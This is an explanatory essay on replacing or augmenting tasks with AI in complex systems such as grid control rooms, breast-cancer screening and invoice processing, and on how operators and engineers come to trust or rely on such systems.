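# Replacing or augmenting tasks with AI in complex systems, and the trust of operators and engineers

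## Tasks, operators, engineers and the meaning of trust

Air traffic control, power grids, hospitals and large software services are complex systems, in which many people, machines and rules interact and a change to one part can alter the work of others in ways that are hard to foresee. The organisations that run these systems have automated parts of them for decades, and they now give some of the work to artificial intelligence (AI). Each time, the people involved have to decide again what and whom they can rely on. Most of the research on this comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and much of its account of trust comes from psychology and the study of organisations.

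Operators, such as controllers, pilots, grid dispatchers and clinicians, run a system in real time. Engineers design, build, test, approve or maintain it. One person can hold both roles. In a software service, for example, the programmer who wrote the code may also keep the service running.

An invented example illustrates most of the definitions. A grid operator watches a transmission line that can safely carry 400 megawatts and now carries 340. She estimates from the weather and the time of day that it will carry 430 megawatts by six o'clock, 30 above its limit. She decides to bring an identical spare line beside it into service, and closes the switch. At six o'clock the two lines carry a little over 215 megawatts each, because the easier path draws in some power that used to flow elsewhere.

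Preventing the overload is a task, a piece of work with a definite result. It is part of a workflow, the sequence of tasks that makes up the control room's work, in which each task uses what earlier ones produced. Her switch also has effects outside her task. A maintenance crew that planned to work on the spare line that night must wait, and the flows in the neighbouring control room's area change.

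### The four stages of a task

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. It splits a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. AI can be used at any of these stages, to a small or large degree.

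| Stage | What the grid operator does | AI to a small degree | AI to a large degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Reads the load on each line | Highlights lines near their limit | Selects which readings she sees |
| Analysing it | Estimates 430 megawatts by six o'clock | Plots past evenings with similar weather | Produces the forecast |
| Deciding | Chooses to bring in the spare line | Lists several possible switchings | Picks one |
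| Acting | Closes the switch | Prepares the command and waits for her to confirm it | Closes the switch without asking |

The degree of automation can differ from stage to stage. A control room might leave the forecast entirely to an AI but not allow it to do any switching. This arrangement has no obvious place in older schemes, which ranked automation on a single scale from full manual control to full autonomy.

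An AI's work at one stage also affects the next. If it selects the readings, it influences the operator's decision, even though she makes it herself. An operator who used to estimate the evening load and now receives an estimate has the new task of judging whether it is good. As Parasuraman and his co-authors wrote, automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

The framework may not reliably predict what operators will do. The human factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to their colleague Kaber, agree with him that models built on human information processing may fail to describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the gap between prediction and observation is frustrating. What happens when people and automation work together probably depends on more than how people process information. It is therefore safer to use the four stages to describe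 where an AI enters a task than to predict how its operator will behave.

### Components learned from data

*Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, defines automation as a device or system that independently performs a function a human formerly carried out. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines it more broadly as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. This definition closely matches the four stages, and it covers machines that only help with a task as well as those that take it over. Neither definition specifies where the machine's behaviour comes from, and much of today's AI differs from conventional automation in this respect.

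An engineer who builds a conventional overload alarm writes a rule, such as one that sounds the alarm when a line carries more than 95 percent of its limit for five minutes. On the 400-megawatt line, that threshold is 380 megawatts. Before the alarm is installed, any colleague can read the rule and work out that a steady 381 megawatts will set it off and a steady 379 will not.

A learned component, or model, gets its behaviour from training. A program works through past examples, such as five years of line loads and weather records, and adjusts many internal numbers until the model's outputs fit those examples. No engineer writes down what the model should forecast for a hot Sunday in June. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) points out that machine learning can produce models more complex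 than any a person could build by hand. This complexity is much of the appeal of machine learning, but it also makes the models hard to understand. An engineer can correct a model by changing its internal numbers directly only if the model is simple or the engineer understands it well.

Because the model learns from examples, it can go wrong on inputs unlike them. Suppose the five years include no evening when tens of thousands of electric cars charged at once. On the first such evening, the model will still return a number, which may give no sign that the case is new. Conditions can also gradually become less like the training data, so that a model that was very accurate at first becomes less so. This is called concept drift. A run of correct outputs is also weaker evidence than it seems because, as Honeycutt and colleagues note, a flaw in a model can produce the right prediction by chance.

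One remedy for drift is to update the model during use with correct answers as they become available. Honeycutt et al. would find support in earlier studies that this works.

 The studies they cite report that such updating does deal with drift.

An update that makes a model more accurate can still make the operator and the model perform worse together. Suppose an operator has learned over a year that the model's forecast of the load on a line is 20 megawatts too low on cold evenings, so she adds 20. On a night when the line will carry 390 megawatts, the model forecasts 370 and she corrects it to 390. After an update removes the error, the model forecasts 390, but she still adds 20 and switches in a spare line that isn't needed.

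AI differs from conventional automation partly in degree. Rule-based software also fails in conditions its designers did not foresee, and engineers update it too, but they can compare the old and new rules to see what changed. Retraining may change all of a model's internal numbers at once, and the practical way to find out what changed is to run both versions on the same cases and compare the results.

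### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

In everyday speech, "trust" can mean a feeling, a decision or an act, but studying operators requires separate terms. Trust is the attitude of expecting someone or something to serve one's goals when one is uncertain and could be harmed. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a machine's output or leaving the task to it, whatever one's attitude. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, measured by how well it does what people rely on it to do under stated conditions. For example, a forecast that comes within 10 megawatts on ordinary weekdays but misses by 80 in a heat wave is trustworthy only on ordinary weekdays.

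This definition of trust follows Lee and See, who apply it to both people and machines. Trust requires both uncertainty and the possibility of harm. If the grid operator could verify every forecast without time or effort, or if an overload did no damage, she would not need to trust anything.

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as something closer to action, a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. This willingness rests on the expectation that the other party will do something important to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control the other party. The definition is meant for a party that the person sees as acting of its own will, so it fits the operator's trust in the engineer who approved the forecasting model better than her trust in the model.

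Lee and See reconcile the two definitions with a sequence from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs feed attitudes, attitudes feed intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances permit. The operator believes that the forecast has been close on most evenings. She expects it to help her tonight, which is trust in Lee and See's sense. She is willing to act on it, which is trust in the sense of Mayer and colleagues. Her behaviour, closing the switch, is reliance.

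Reserving the word "trust" for an attitude makes it possible to separate its effect on behaviour from those of workload, awareness of the situation and self-confidence, which Lee and See list among the other influences. Suppose an operator follows 60 percent of an AI's proposals on quiet nights and 90 percent on busy ones. If trust meant following proposals, her trust would go up by half whenever the control room got busy. A likelier explanation is that she has less time to think of something better.

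Trusting something also differs from finding it predictable. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news. His employees can predict this, so they will not risk telling him any. Similarly, control room operators can predict that an alarm will give a false warning in every thunderstorm, but no operator trusts it during one.

Time pressure can easily lead operators to rely on an AI they do not trust. Suppose an operator has four minutes before a line overloads. An AI proposes a switching action that she doubts, but a proper check would take ten minutes and she has no other plan, so she follows the proposal. Mayer and colleagues describe the same thing between people, who may cooperate with someone they do not trust when they have no alternative.

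Operators can also trust automation without using it. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but don't have time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. If an excellent forecasting tool takes 15 minutes to set up for a newly built line, the operator may well do the estimate by hand and trust the tool as much as before.

Trust is harmful when the system is untrustworthy. Lee and See describe how the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They also report the opposite error in paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. Strictly, the grounding shows only that the crew relied on the navigation system. That they also trusted it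 is a very plausible inference, since they had a whole day to check it.

Experiments can more cleanly separate people's trust in a system from its trustworthiness. Honeycutt and colleagues had participants work with systems whose true accuracy stayed constant. Those who worked with a system that located objects in images came to think it less accurate over time, while those who worked with a system that sorted texts by topic came to think it more accurate. Labelling pictures and texts is very different from running a power grid, so the direction of the change may not carry over. But the results show that people's estimate of a system's accuracy can change even when the accuracy doesn't.

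Much of the research on AI blurs these terms. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) covers 65 articles and finds "appropriate trust" defined in several incompatible ways. The review itself calls trust appropriate when a person's belief about an AI's trustworthiness matches its actual trustworthiness. One of the definitions it collected instead counts how often people follow a model when it is right and decline to when it is wrong, which is a measure of reliance. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) similarly argues that researchers treat well-judged trust and well-judged reliance as distinct ideas but measure them in largely the same way, for example by how often a user follows the AI's predictions. That measure would count the operator with four minutes to spare as trusting.

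Trustworthiness presupposes a standard of correctness, which is clearer for some tasks than for others. The operator can check the forecast at six o'clock by seeing whether the line carries about 430 megawatts. The proposal to close the spare line is harder to judge. It ends the overload but leaves no reserve if a storm takes out another line, so whether it is right depends on how much the control room values that reserve. Benk and Sokol argue that asking whether to trust the AI suits well-defined problems, and that in ill-defined ones trusting it is only one of several ways to manage uncertainty. The operator could also follow a standing rule, take a small, reversible step, or ask a more experienced colleague. Benk and Sokol do not claim that trust is irrelevant, and much control-room work is well-defined enough for the question to make sense.

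The remaining problem is how to find out whether an AI is trustworthy. Lee and See sort the relevant information into performance (what the automation does and has done), process (how it works, and whether that suits the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it, and whether the present use falls within their intent). Operators mostly see performance, one shift at a time, and may see very little of it in the rare emergencies that matter most. Engineers can examine process and purpose, and can test the system on thousands of cases before anyone depends on it, but a learned model has no written rules for them to read. Operators also rely on the engineers' judgement. Lee and See observe that people trust engineers because of the education and regulation behind the role, regardless of the individual engineer's ability.

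Any AI that enters such work therefore raises the questions of what operators can learn about it by working with it and what engineers can learn by inspecting it before operators have to rely on it.

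## Replacing a task and augmenting it

An organisation replaces a task when it gives an AI work that a person used to do, so that no person does it in normal operation. It augments a task when a person still does the work, but with information, advice or proposals from the AI. In the grid control room, a model that closes the switch on its own replaces the operator's switching, while one that highlights heavily loaded lines augments her search for overloads. The distinction depends on who does the task, which can differ from who is officially in charge of it.

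### Cases near the boundary

Suppose an AI proposes switchings and the operator has accepted all 500 of its proposals this year. The control room's procedures leave the decision to her, so the AI is augmenting her work if she checks the proposals before accepting them. Her acceptance record isn't enough to tell whether she does. If every proposal was sound, an operator who worked through the power flows each time would have accepted all 500, and so would one who confirmed them without looking. The two would act differently only on a bad proposal, so a trainer could test the operator in a simulator by mixing 20 faulty proposals with 200 good ones. If she rejects 18 of the 20, she is still deciding and the AI is augmenting her work. If she accepts all 20, the AI has in effect replaced her at deciding, and she only confirms its choices.

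Now suppose the AI announces each switching operation and carries it out after ten seconds unless the operator vetoes it, but she needs two minutes to check it properly. In normal running, the AI has replaced her in both deciding and acting. Her new task is to watch for anything that looks wrong at a glance. With a ten-minute delay she could check each operation, and if she did, she would again take part in the decision. But if another fault kept her on the telephone, the AI would still close the switch, whereas a system that needed her approval would leave it open. Which system is safer depends on whether a wrong operation or a missed one does more damage.

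An AI can also filter what a person sees. Suppose 300 alarms come in during a storm and the AI shows the operator only 12. The AI proposes nothing and she makes every decision herself, so it augments her deciding, but it has replaced her at sorting the alarms. It therefore makes sense to apply the two terms to one task at a time and not to a whole system. The operator can examine a bad proposal, but she can't examine an alarm that never reaches her screen. If the filter hides a fault warning on the spare line, she may reason carefully and still bring that damaged line into service.

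### From Fitts's list to levels of automation

In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts and nine co-authors published a report on the design of air navigation and traffic control, which included a list of 11 statements about whether people or machines perform a given function better. According to the list, machines are better at speed, repetition and deduction, and people are better at improvisation, judgement and induction. Read literally, it means that engineers should automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people. Human factors researchers call this kind of division function allocation, and they later nicknamed the list MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". *The ironies of human factors* (2025) describes automation, training and design as Fitts's three main remedies for unreliable human performance.

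The 1951 report was more cautious than the nickname suggests. Fitts and his co-authors admitted that they could not foresee what machines engineers would one day build, and they recognised that cost, training and the upkeep of skills also matter. They were right to be cautious about future machines. They wrote that nobody had built a machine that could reason inductively, from particular cases to a general pattern, but a model that learns to forecast from five years of line loads now does a version of this. As Jamieson and Skraaning note, Fitts and his co-authors also saw the need for a research programme to collect the data that a real comparison of people and machines would require.

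The list assigns each function to either the person or the machine. In a 1978 study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles, Sheridan and Verplank described ten levels of automation between those extremes. At the low levels, the computer offers options or suggests one. Further up, it acts if the person approves, or it selects an action and informs the person in plenty of time to stop it. At the highest levels, it does the whole job and may not report what it did. A system that gives a person ten seconds to veto a decision that takes two minutes to check belongs nearer the top of the scale than the word "veto" suggests.

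The levels describe how a person and a machine share one task, but not how changing that division affects the rest of the work. Much of the later dispute about function allocation is about these effects.

### The substitution argument

The usual argument for handing a task to a machine has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The machine does the task better than the person.
2. The other tasks stay the same.
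3. Therefore the whole system works better when the machine does the task.

"Better" has to mean better for whoever uses the result. Suppose a model's load forecasts are off by 12 megawatts on average and an operator's by 15, but on very hot evenings the model's are off by 80 and the operator's by 30. If overloads happen mainly on very hot evenings, the operator's forecasts are more useful for anticipating them, even though the model's average error is lower.

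Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, dispute the premise that automating one task leaves the others unchanged. They argue that automation has qualitative effects, because it transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. A list dividing functions between people and machines cannot capture these effects, however detailed it is. Dekker and Woods would ask "How do we make them get along together?" instead of how to allocate the functions. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, had already warned that automating an industrial process may expand rather than eliminate problems with its human operator.

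In an invented example, an operator makes 12 load forecasts per shift, at ten minutes each. By the substitution argument, having a model do the forecasting saves the control room two hours. But the operator now spends 36 minutes checking the forecasts, at three minutes each, and another 30 minutes correcting two that are wrong. A colleague in the maintenance office spends 20 minutes entering planned outages so that the model can allow for them. The net gain is 34 minutes. It could easily have been a loss, and a study that timed only the forecasting would still have counted a gain of two hours.

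Dekker and Woods's objection defeats the argument, but the conclusion may still be true. The control room in the example did save 34 minutes. Defenders of function allocation can also argue that someone has to decide whether the model or the operator makes the forecast, and that advice to make people and machines cooperate does not settle this. They hold that Fitts's list captures the most important regularity in automation, which is that automating a function makes sense if and only if the machine outperforms the person. They can repair the argument by replacing the claim that other tasks stay the same with the weaker claim that the gain on this task outweighs any harm from changes to the others.

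The repaired argument is valid, but its new premise is hard to establish in advance. If automation changes people's routines in ways that nobody foresees, engineers cannot add up its drawbacks at the design stage. It is probably most reasonable to treat an allocation of tasks as a hypothesis. Comparing the abilities of people and machines is a good way to choose which allocation to try, but only a trial of the whole workflow can show whether the choice was good.

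### The tasks that AI creates

When a machine takes over a task, someone still has to make sure it works properly. Part of this work is supervisory control, which *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues, 2023) describes as initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. The paper cites workshops in which experienced pilots and air traffic controllers expected monitoring, teamwork and task allocation to be challenging in a highly automated workplace. Becoming a supervisor often changes the demands on a person without reducing them. The table lists the main new tasks in a control room where AI forecasts loads and proposes switching operations.

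| New task | Example | Who is likely to receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Noticing that the forecasts have stopped updating | The operator on shift |
| Checking | Comparing a proposed switching with the state of the lines | The operator on shift |
| Correcting | Overriding a bad forecast and recording the right value | The operator, then the engineer who updates the model |
| Feeding data | Entering planned outages in a form the model can use | Maintenance planners |
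| Explaining | Telling the neighbouring control room why a line came into service | The operator or her manager |

Some of this work goes to people who gain nothing from the AI. The maintenance planners in the example never made load forecasts, so the AI saves them no work to make up for the new data entry. They may enter the data late or carelessly, which would make the forecasts less accurate for reasons the operator cannot see.

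### A second reader in Swedish breast screening

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast) and recall the woman for further tests if they suspect cancer. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested a workflow in which an AI selects the examinations to be read by two radiologists. The trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women at four Swedish sites to this workflow or to standard double reading (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

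The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored up to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score while they read. For scores of 8 and above, they could switch on the AI's marks on suspicious areas after first reading the images without them. For the roughly 1 percent of examinations with the highest scores, they were instructed to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

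This workflow both replaces and augments tasks. About 92 percent of the women in the AI group had their images read by one radiologist instead of two, so the AI's scoring replaced their second reading. The AI augmented the remaining reading by giving the radiologist scores and marks. Choosing who gets a second reading was a new task, because everyone gets one under the standard procedure.

| Result | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
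|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

The number of readings fell by 44.2 percent, and the radiologists found 29 percent more cancers with almost the same number of false positives (women recalled who did not have cancer). They held slightly more consensus meetings, in which two radiologists settle a difficult case together, but these did not cancel out the saving in readings. The time saved may differ from 44.2 percent, because a radiologist who is the only reader, or who has the AI's marks to consider, may spend more or less time on each reading.

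The trial also deliberately changed the radiologists' other work. Hernström and colleagues explain that they showed radiologists the scores to bias them usefully, towards fewer false alarms in low-risk examinations and fewer missed cancers in high-risk ones. The trial changed the number of readers, the information they had and the marks on the images at once, so nobody can tell from its results how much each change contributed. The extra cancers found are evidence for the whole workflow, but they do not show that the AI reads mammograms better than the second radiologist did.

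The radiologists also had new checking to do. The AI put 655 examinations in its highest risk group, and the radiologists recalled only 38.9 percent of these women, dismissing about 400 of the AI's strongest warnings. If they had recalled all 655, the number of recalls would have risen by more than a third. The AI returned no score for another 368 examinations. The procedure for such cases was ordinary double reading, which a clinic could not have done if it had let its second readers go.

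Reading with the AI may be a skill. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the interim analysis of the first 80,033 participants found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Over the whole trial, the rates were 6.4 and 5.0. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have got used to working with the AI and perhaps come to trust it more. Chance could also explain a change of this size.

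A screening programme can find more cancers without doing more good if the additional ones would never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore the number of interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose between rounds or within two years of the last one. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group, a ratio of 0.88 (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI workflow as no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20 percent or more. The upper limit of the interval, an 18 percent increase, narrowly meets this condition.

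The same interval includes a ratio of 1, which would mean no difference. Even so, ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), a news report supplied by the *Lancet*, presents a 12 percent reduction as an effect of the AI. The reduction amounts to 11 women, with about 53,000 in each group. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, rightly calls it non-significant.

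Gommers and colleagues also found that screening caught 80.5 percent of the cancers in the AI group (338 of 420) and 73.8 percent in the standard group (262 of 355), a statistically significant difference. The totals include both the cancers found at screening and the interval cancers. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, but 65 more were diagnosed in the AI group. Chance may account for some of the difference. Some probably reflects cancers still undetected in the standard group after two years, and a few of the additional cancers might never have caused symptoms. Such harmless cancers are less likely to explain most of the difference, because Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the low-grade early growths that would raise the most concern about needless treatment. Later screening rounds should make the reasons for the difference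 clearer.

The result may not hold in every clinic, because the trial took place in one country, with one AI system and one make of mammography machine, and most of its radiologists were very experienced. Within those limits, the trial provides close to the evidence required for the repaired substitution argument, because it measured the whole screening workflow rather than the AI's accuracy alone.

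### What accountants still checked

Invoice processing is more routine, and vendors aim to automate it completely. One vendor's learning system follows an accountant's work and forms rules for each client. It then processes invoices while the accountant reviews them, and each correction changes the rules. Finally, with the accountant's permission, it processes some invoices without human involvement. Researchers interviewed nine accountants who used the system, most of whom were still moving towards full automation.

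All the accountants checked the system's work closely at first and less as time went on. They looked at which invoices it had processed, whether it had read the sums and value-added tax correctly, and whether invoices of that kind should go through automatically at all. The system shows its confidence in each invoice as a percentage. Most accountants paid attention to this figure, especially when it was low, but checks continued even when it was high. One accountant who had used the system for more than two years still spot-checked invoices that it passed with 100 percent confidence.

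The accountants had several reasons for checking. Much of the information needed to tell whether an invoice is correct is not on the invoice. Farms and building firms follow different tax rules, and one client may have an unusual staff benefit or a habit of misspelling things. Some accountants refused automation for particular clients because they knew how irregular those clients' invoices were. Checking early also saved effort, since an error is easier to fix immediately than after it has reached the monthly report. Finally, the accountants were responsible to the client for the result, and one remarked that an accountant cannot tell a client that a robot made the mistake.

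The accountants in these interviews described several of the new tasks in the control room table. They checked and corrected the system's output, supplied its training data through their own work, and explained special tax cases to its developers. They did not find the checking very time-consuming and expected to save time overall. But there were only nine of them, all volunteers, mostly enthusiastic about new technology and recruited at first through the vendor, and the interviews did not measure errors or hours. The interviews are good evidence of what these accountants checked and why, but not of whether the checking was worth the time it took.

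The interviews also suggest that accountants will find it harder over time to judge the output of a fully automated system. They judge output using what they learn about a client's affairs from processing invoices by hand, and full automation removes that work. This kind of skill loss often follows automation.

### When to replace and when to augment

The best argument for full replacement is that a person who checks a good machine can make the result worse. Let *e* be the share of cases the machine gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the checker corrects, and *f* the share of correct results that the checker changes to wrong ones. Checking reduces the number of errors only if

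*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

Suppose a machine makes 1,000 switching decisions and gets 2 percent wrong. The operator corrects half of the 20 errors but also overrules 3 percent of the 980 good decisions, about 29 of them, leaving 39 errors instead of 20. She would reduce the total only if she overruled fewer than about 1 in 100 good decisions. If the machine's error rate fell to 0.2 percent, the limit would be about 1 in 1,000. As the machine gets better, it becomes harder for the operator to improve on it, and her time costs money in any case.

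Mammography provides some evidence that replacement can work. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review of work published from 2015 to 2025, describes ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial that compared several ways of reading the same examinations. One radiologist with AI detected 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists, and AI alone detected 0.98 times as many. Both met the trial's standard for being no worse than two radiologists. The trial's senior author, Fredrik Strand, told AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, that AI could now "assist and replace" radiologists' readings.

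Radiologists still contributed to the figure for the AI alone, though. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that two radiologists in ScreenTrustCAD read every examination without seeing the AI's results, and that examinations the AI scored above a threshold went to a consensus conference. The trial is therefore good evidence for replacing a radiologist at the initial reading, but much weaker evidence for letting the AI decide whom to recall. In MASAI, radiologists dismissed most of the AI's strongest warnings, so the decision to recall clearly involved a lot of human work. In the *Lancet*'s news release, which ecancer republished, Gommers said that the MASAI results do not support replacing health professionals, since at least one radiologist still has to read each examination.

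Replacement is also less attractive when some errors do more damage than others. In the switching example, suppose each of the ten errors the operator corrects would have caused an overload, each of the 29 she adds is a needless switching, and an overload does ten times as much damage as a needless switching. She then prevents 100 units of damage and causes 29, so keeping her reduces the total damage even though she nearly doubles the number of errors.

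The case for augmentation is strongest where conditions vary and the person has relevant information that the machine lacks. For example, accountants know their clients, and an operator may know that a factory on her network will restart tonight after a strike. Such knowledge helps only in some cases, and a person without it may add very little. One accountant would probably have put more trust in the system than in a colleague to process an unfamiliar client's invoices over the holidays.

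The need for someone to answer for the result is another argument for augmentation, but it holds only where the person has enough time, information and authority to change the outcome. An operator with ten seconds to veto a switching operation may be blamed for it without having had a real chance to prevent it. Someone can also answer for a task without a person doing it. A hospital can answer for an automatic laboratory analyser without having a technician repeat every test, provided that it chose the machine carefully and keeps testing it.

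An organisation can also decide case by case whether to automate, as the accountants did when they allowed automation for some clients and refused it for others. In MASAI, the AI's score determined which examinations got a second human reading. If a model scores an unusual case as easy, this kind of sorting removes human attention where it would have helped. The accountants avoided this problem by sorting the clients themselves, based on what they knew about each one.

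## How operators form trust in a machine

The accountants who automated their invoice processing checked the system closely at first and less over time, and it is natural to say they came to trust it. Some philosophers would object, because they think people can rely on a machine but not trust it.

### Trust or mere reliance

The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Someone who trusts another person counts on that person's goodwill and so risks betrayal, while someone who merely relies on another person's habits risks only disappointment. In Baier's example, Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock, and would have been disappointed but not betrayed if he had overslept.

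Mark Ryan applied the distinction to AI in *In AI We Trust* (2020). His argument is roughly this:

1. To trust someone is to count on their goodwill or on their sense of responsibility.
2. An AI has no goodwill and cannot bear responsibility.
3. Therefore people can rely on an AI but cannot trust it.

Ryan accepts that AI fits a third account of trust, on which trust is a well-founded prediction that the other party will do what one needs. But he regards this as reliance rather than trust. He also worries that calling an AI trustworthy shifts responsibility away from the people who build and use it.

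Researchers who study operators mostly reject the first premise. They define trust functionally, by its role in people's decisions, whatever the trusted party is like inside. Lee and See argue that the word applies to automation because trust affects how people rely on each other, and laboratory and workplace studies have found that it also affects reliance on automation. In *The dynamics of trust*, Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) directly compared automation with human partners in equivalent process-control tasks. In their first experiment, trust was related to handing over tasks in the same way for both, though more weakly for human partners.

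This result supports the functional notion but doesn't refute Ryan, whose claim is about what the trusted party must be like, not how the person trusting behaves. Much of the dispute is therefore about what the word "trust" means. Ryan's worry about responsibility is more substantial, and researchers can accept it while keeping their functional notion. If a load forecast fails on a hot evening, the grid operator can fairly blame the engineer who approved the model for such evenings, but it would make no sense to blame the model. She can trust the model in the functional sense and the engineer in Baier's sense.

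### What trust rests on

Operators can base trust on the three kinds of information that Lee and See distinguish: performance, process and purpose. *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale* (2024) links performance to a system's perceived reliability, predictability and ability, and process to whether people can form a mental model of the system, a picture of how it works that lets them predict what it will do. When the system learns from data, an operator can observe only part of each.

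| Basis | The operator's question | What she can observe of a learned load forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | How well does it do? | How close it came on her own shifts |
| Process | How does it work, and does that suit tonight? | Its inputs, patterns in its errors, and any confidence score or explanation it displays |
| Purpose | What did its designers build it for? | Her training, the manual and the engineers' word |

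An operator may work a whole year of shifts without seeing a serious weakness in the model's performance. If three very hot evenings fall on her shifts in a year, and the model's forecast goes badly wrong on one such evening in five, the chance that she sees no bad forecast is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent. The model's process is harder still to learn, because an explanation of tonight's forecast does not give her a rule for working out tomorrow's. She depends on other people to learn the model's purpose. If the engineers designed it for planning maintenance a day ahead, she cannot learn from a run of good forecasts that it is unsuitable for switching decisions ten minutes ahead.

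People respond to how a machine works as well as to its results. Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024), in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, had 80 people search a hidden grid for odd circles alongside software agents. The agents reported 20, 50 or 100 percent of the odd circles they found. Some swept the grid row by row, some wandered at random, and others went straight to each target, which looked like wandering but worked very well. An earlier analysis by two of the researchers found that people trusted more capable agents more, but also gave higher ratings to agents whose movements were easier to follow. People may therefore trust an agent with an orderly method more than its results justify.

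Two operators who have seen the same forecasts may still trust the model differently. Hoff and Bashir (2015) explain such differences with three layers of trust, summarised in *Understanding Is Key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018). Dispositional trust comes from the person's background, personality and attitudes. A new operator who likes computers, for example, may trust the forecast on her first evening, before she has learned anything about it. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as workload and the difficulty of the task. Learned trust comes from the automation itself, including its behaviour and reliability.

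Balfe and colleagues cite a study in which the people who expected the most from automation, and were most inclined to trust it, lost the most trust when it failed. Parasuraman and Riley reviewed how people use and misuse automation and concluded that trust, workload and risk can all influence its use, but that interactions between these factors and large differences between people make an individual's use hard to predict.

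### The pasteurisation experiments

Much of the early evidence on how trust changes comes from a simulated pasteurisation plant. In John Lee and Neville Moray's 1992 version, participants controlled two pumps and a heater, and could set each to automatic or manual. Balfe and colleagues caution that such laboratory studies use novices, often students, who have little time to learn the system.

Bonnie Muir, who also worked with Moray, used such a plant to test a theory of trust adapted from relationships between people. The theory predicted that trust would rest first on a machine's predictability, then on its dependability, and last on faith that it will cope with new situations. According to *Revisiting Trust in Machines*, the results suggested the opposite order. A new user has no record to go on, so they may have to start with faith.

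According to *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023), Muir and Moray's experiments also showed that trust comes in degrees and that temporary errors can reduce it even when they do no lasting harm to the plant's operation. Balfe and colleagues add that small errors may greatly reduce trust, while operators become less and less sensitive to larger ones, so the loss of trust need not be proportional to the size of the error.

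Lee and Moray studied how trust changes over time. As Dekarske and colleagues describe the experiment, a pump failed for a single trial on one day and for every trial on another. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) puts the two faults at trials 26 and 40, and reports a sharp decline in trust after them. Participants rated their trust on a ten-point scale, and Lee and Moray fitted a time-series equation to the ratings. Dekarske and colleagues print it as follows:

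Trust(*t*) = φ₁ Trust(*t*−1) + A₁ Performance(*t*) + A₁φ₂ Performance(*t*−1) + A₂ Fault(*t*) + A₂φ₃ Fault(*t*−1) + *a*(*t*)

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| φ₁ Trust(*t*−1) | The part of the last trial's trust that carries over |
| A₁ Performance(*t*) | The effect of how well the plant did on this trial |
| A₁φ₂ Performance(*t*−1) | The remaining direct effect of how well it did on the last trial |
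| A₂ Fault(*t*) | The effect of a fault on this trial |
| A₂φ₃ Fault(*t*−1) | The remaining direct effect of a fault on the last trial |
| *a*(*t*) | Random variation that the other terms don't explain |

In an invented example, an operator's trust is normally 8, the plant's output stays the same, and each fault counts as 1. The equation gives the change from her normal trust, with φ₁ = 0.6, A₂ = −2 and φ₃ = 0.2. A fault on a single trial lowers her trust to 6. On the next trial, 60% of that two-point loss carries over and the past fault subtracts another 0.4, so her trust is 6.4. It then rises to about 7.0 and 7.4 on the following two trials. A fault that continues lowers her trust further, to 6, 4.4 and about 3.4 on the first three trials and eventually to 2.

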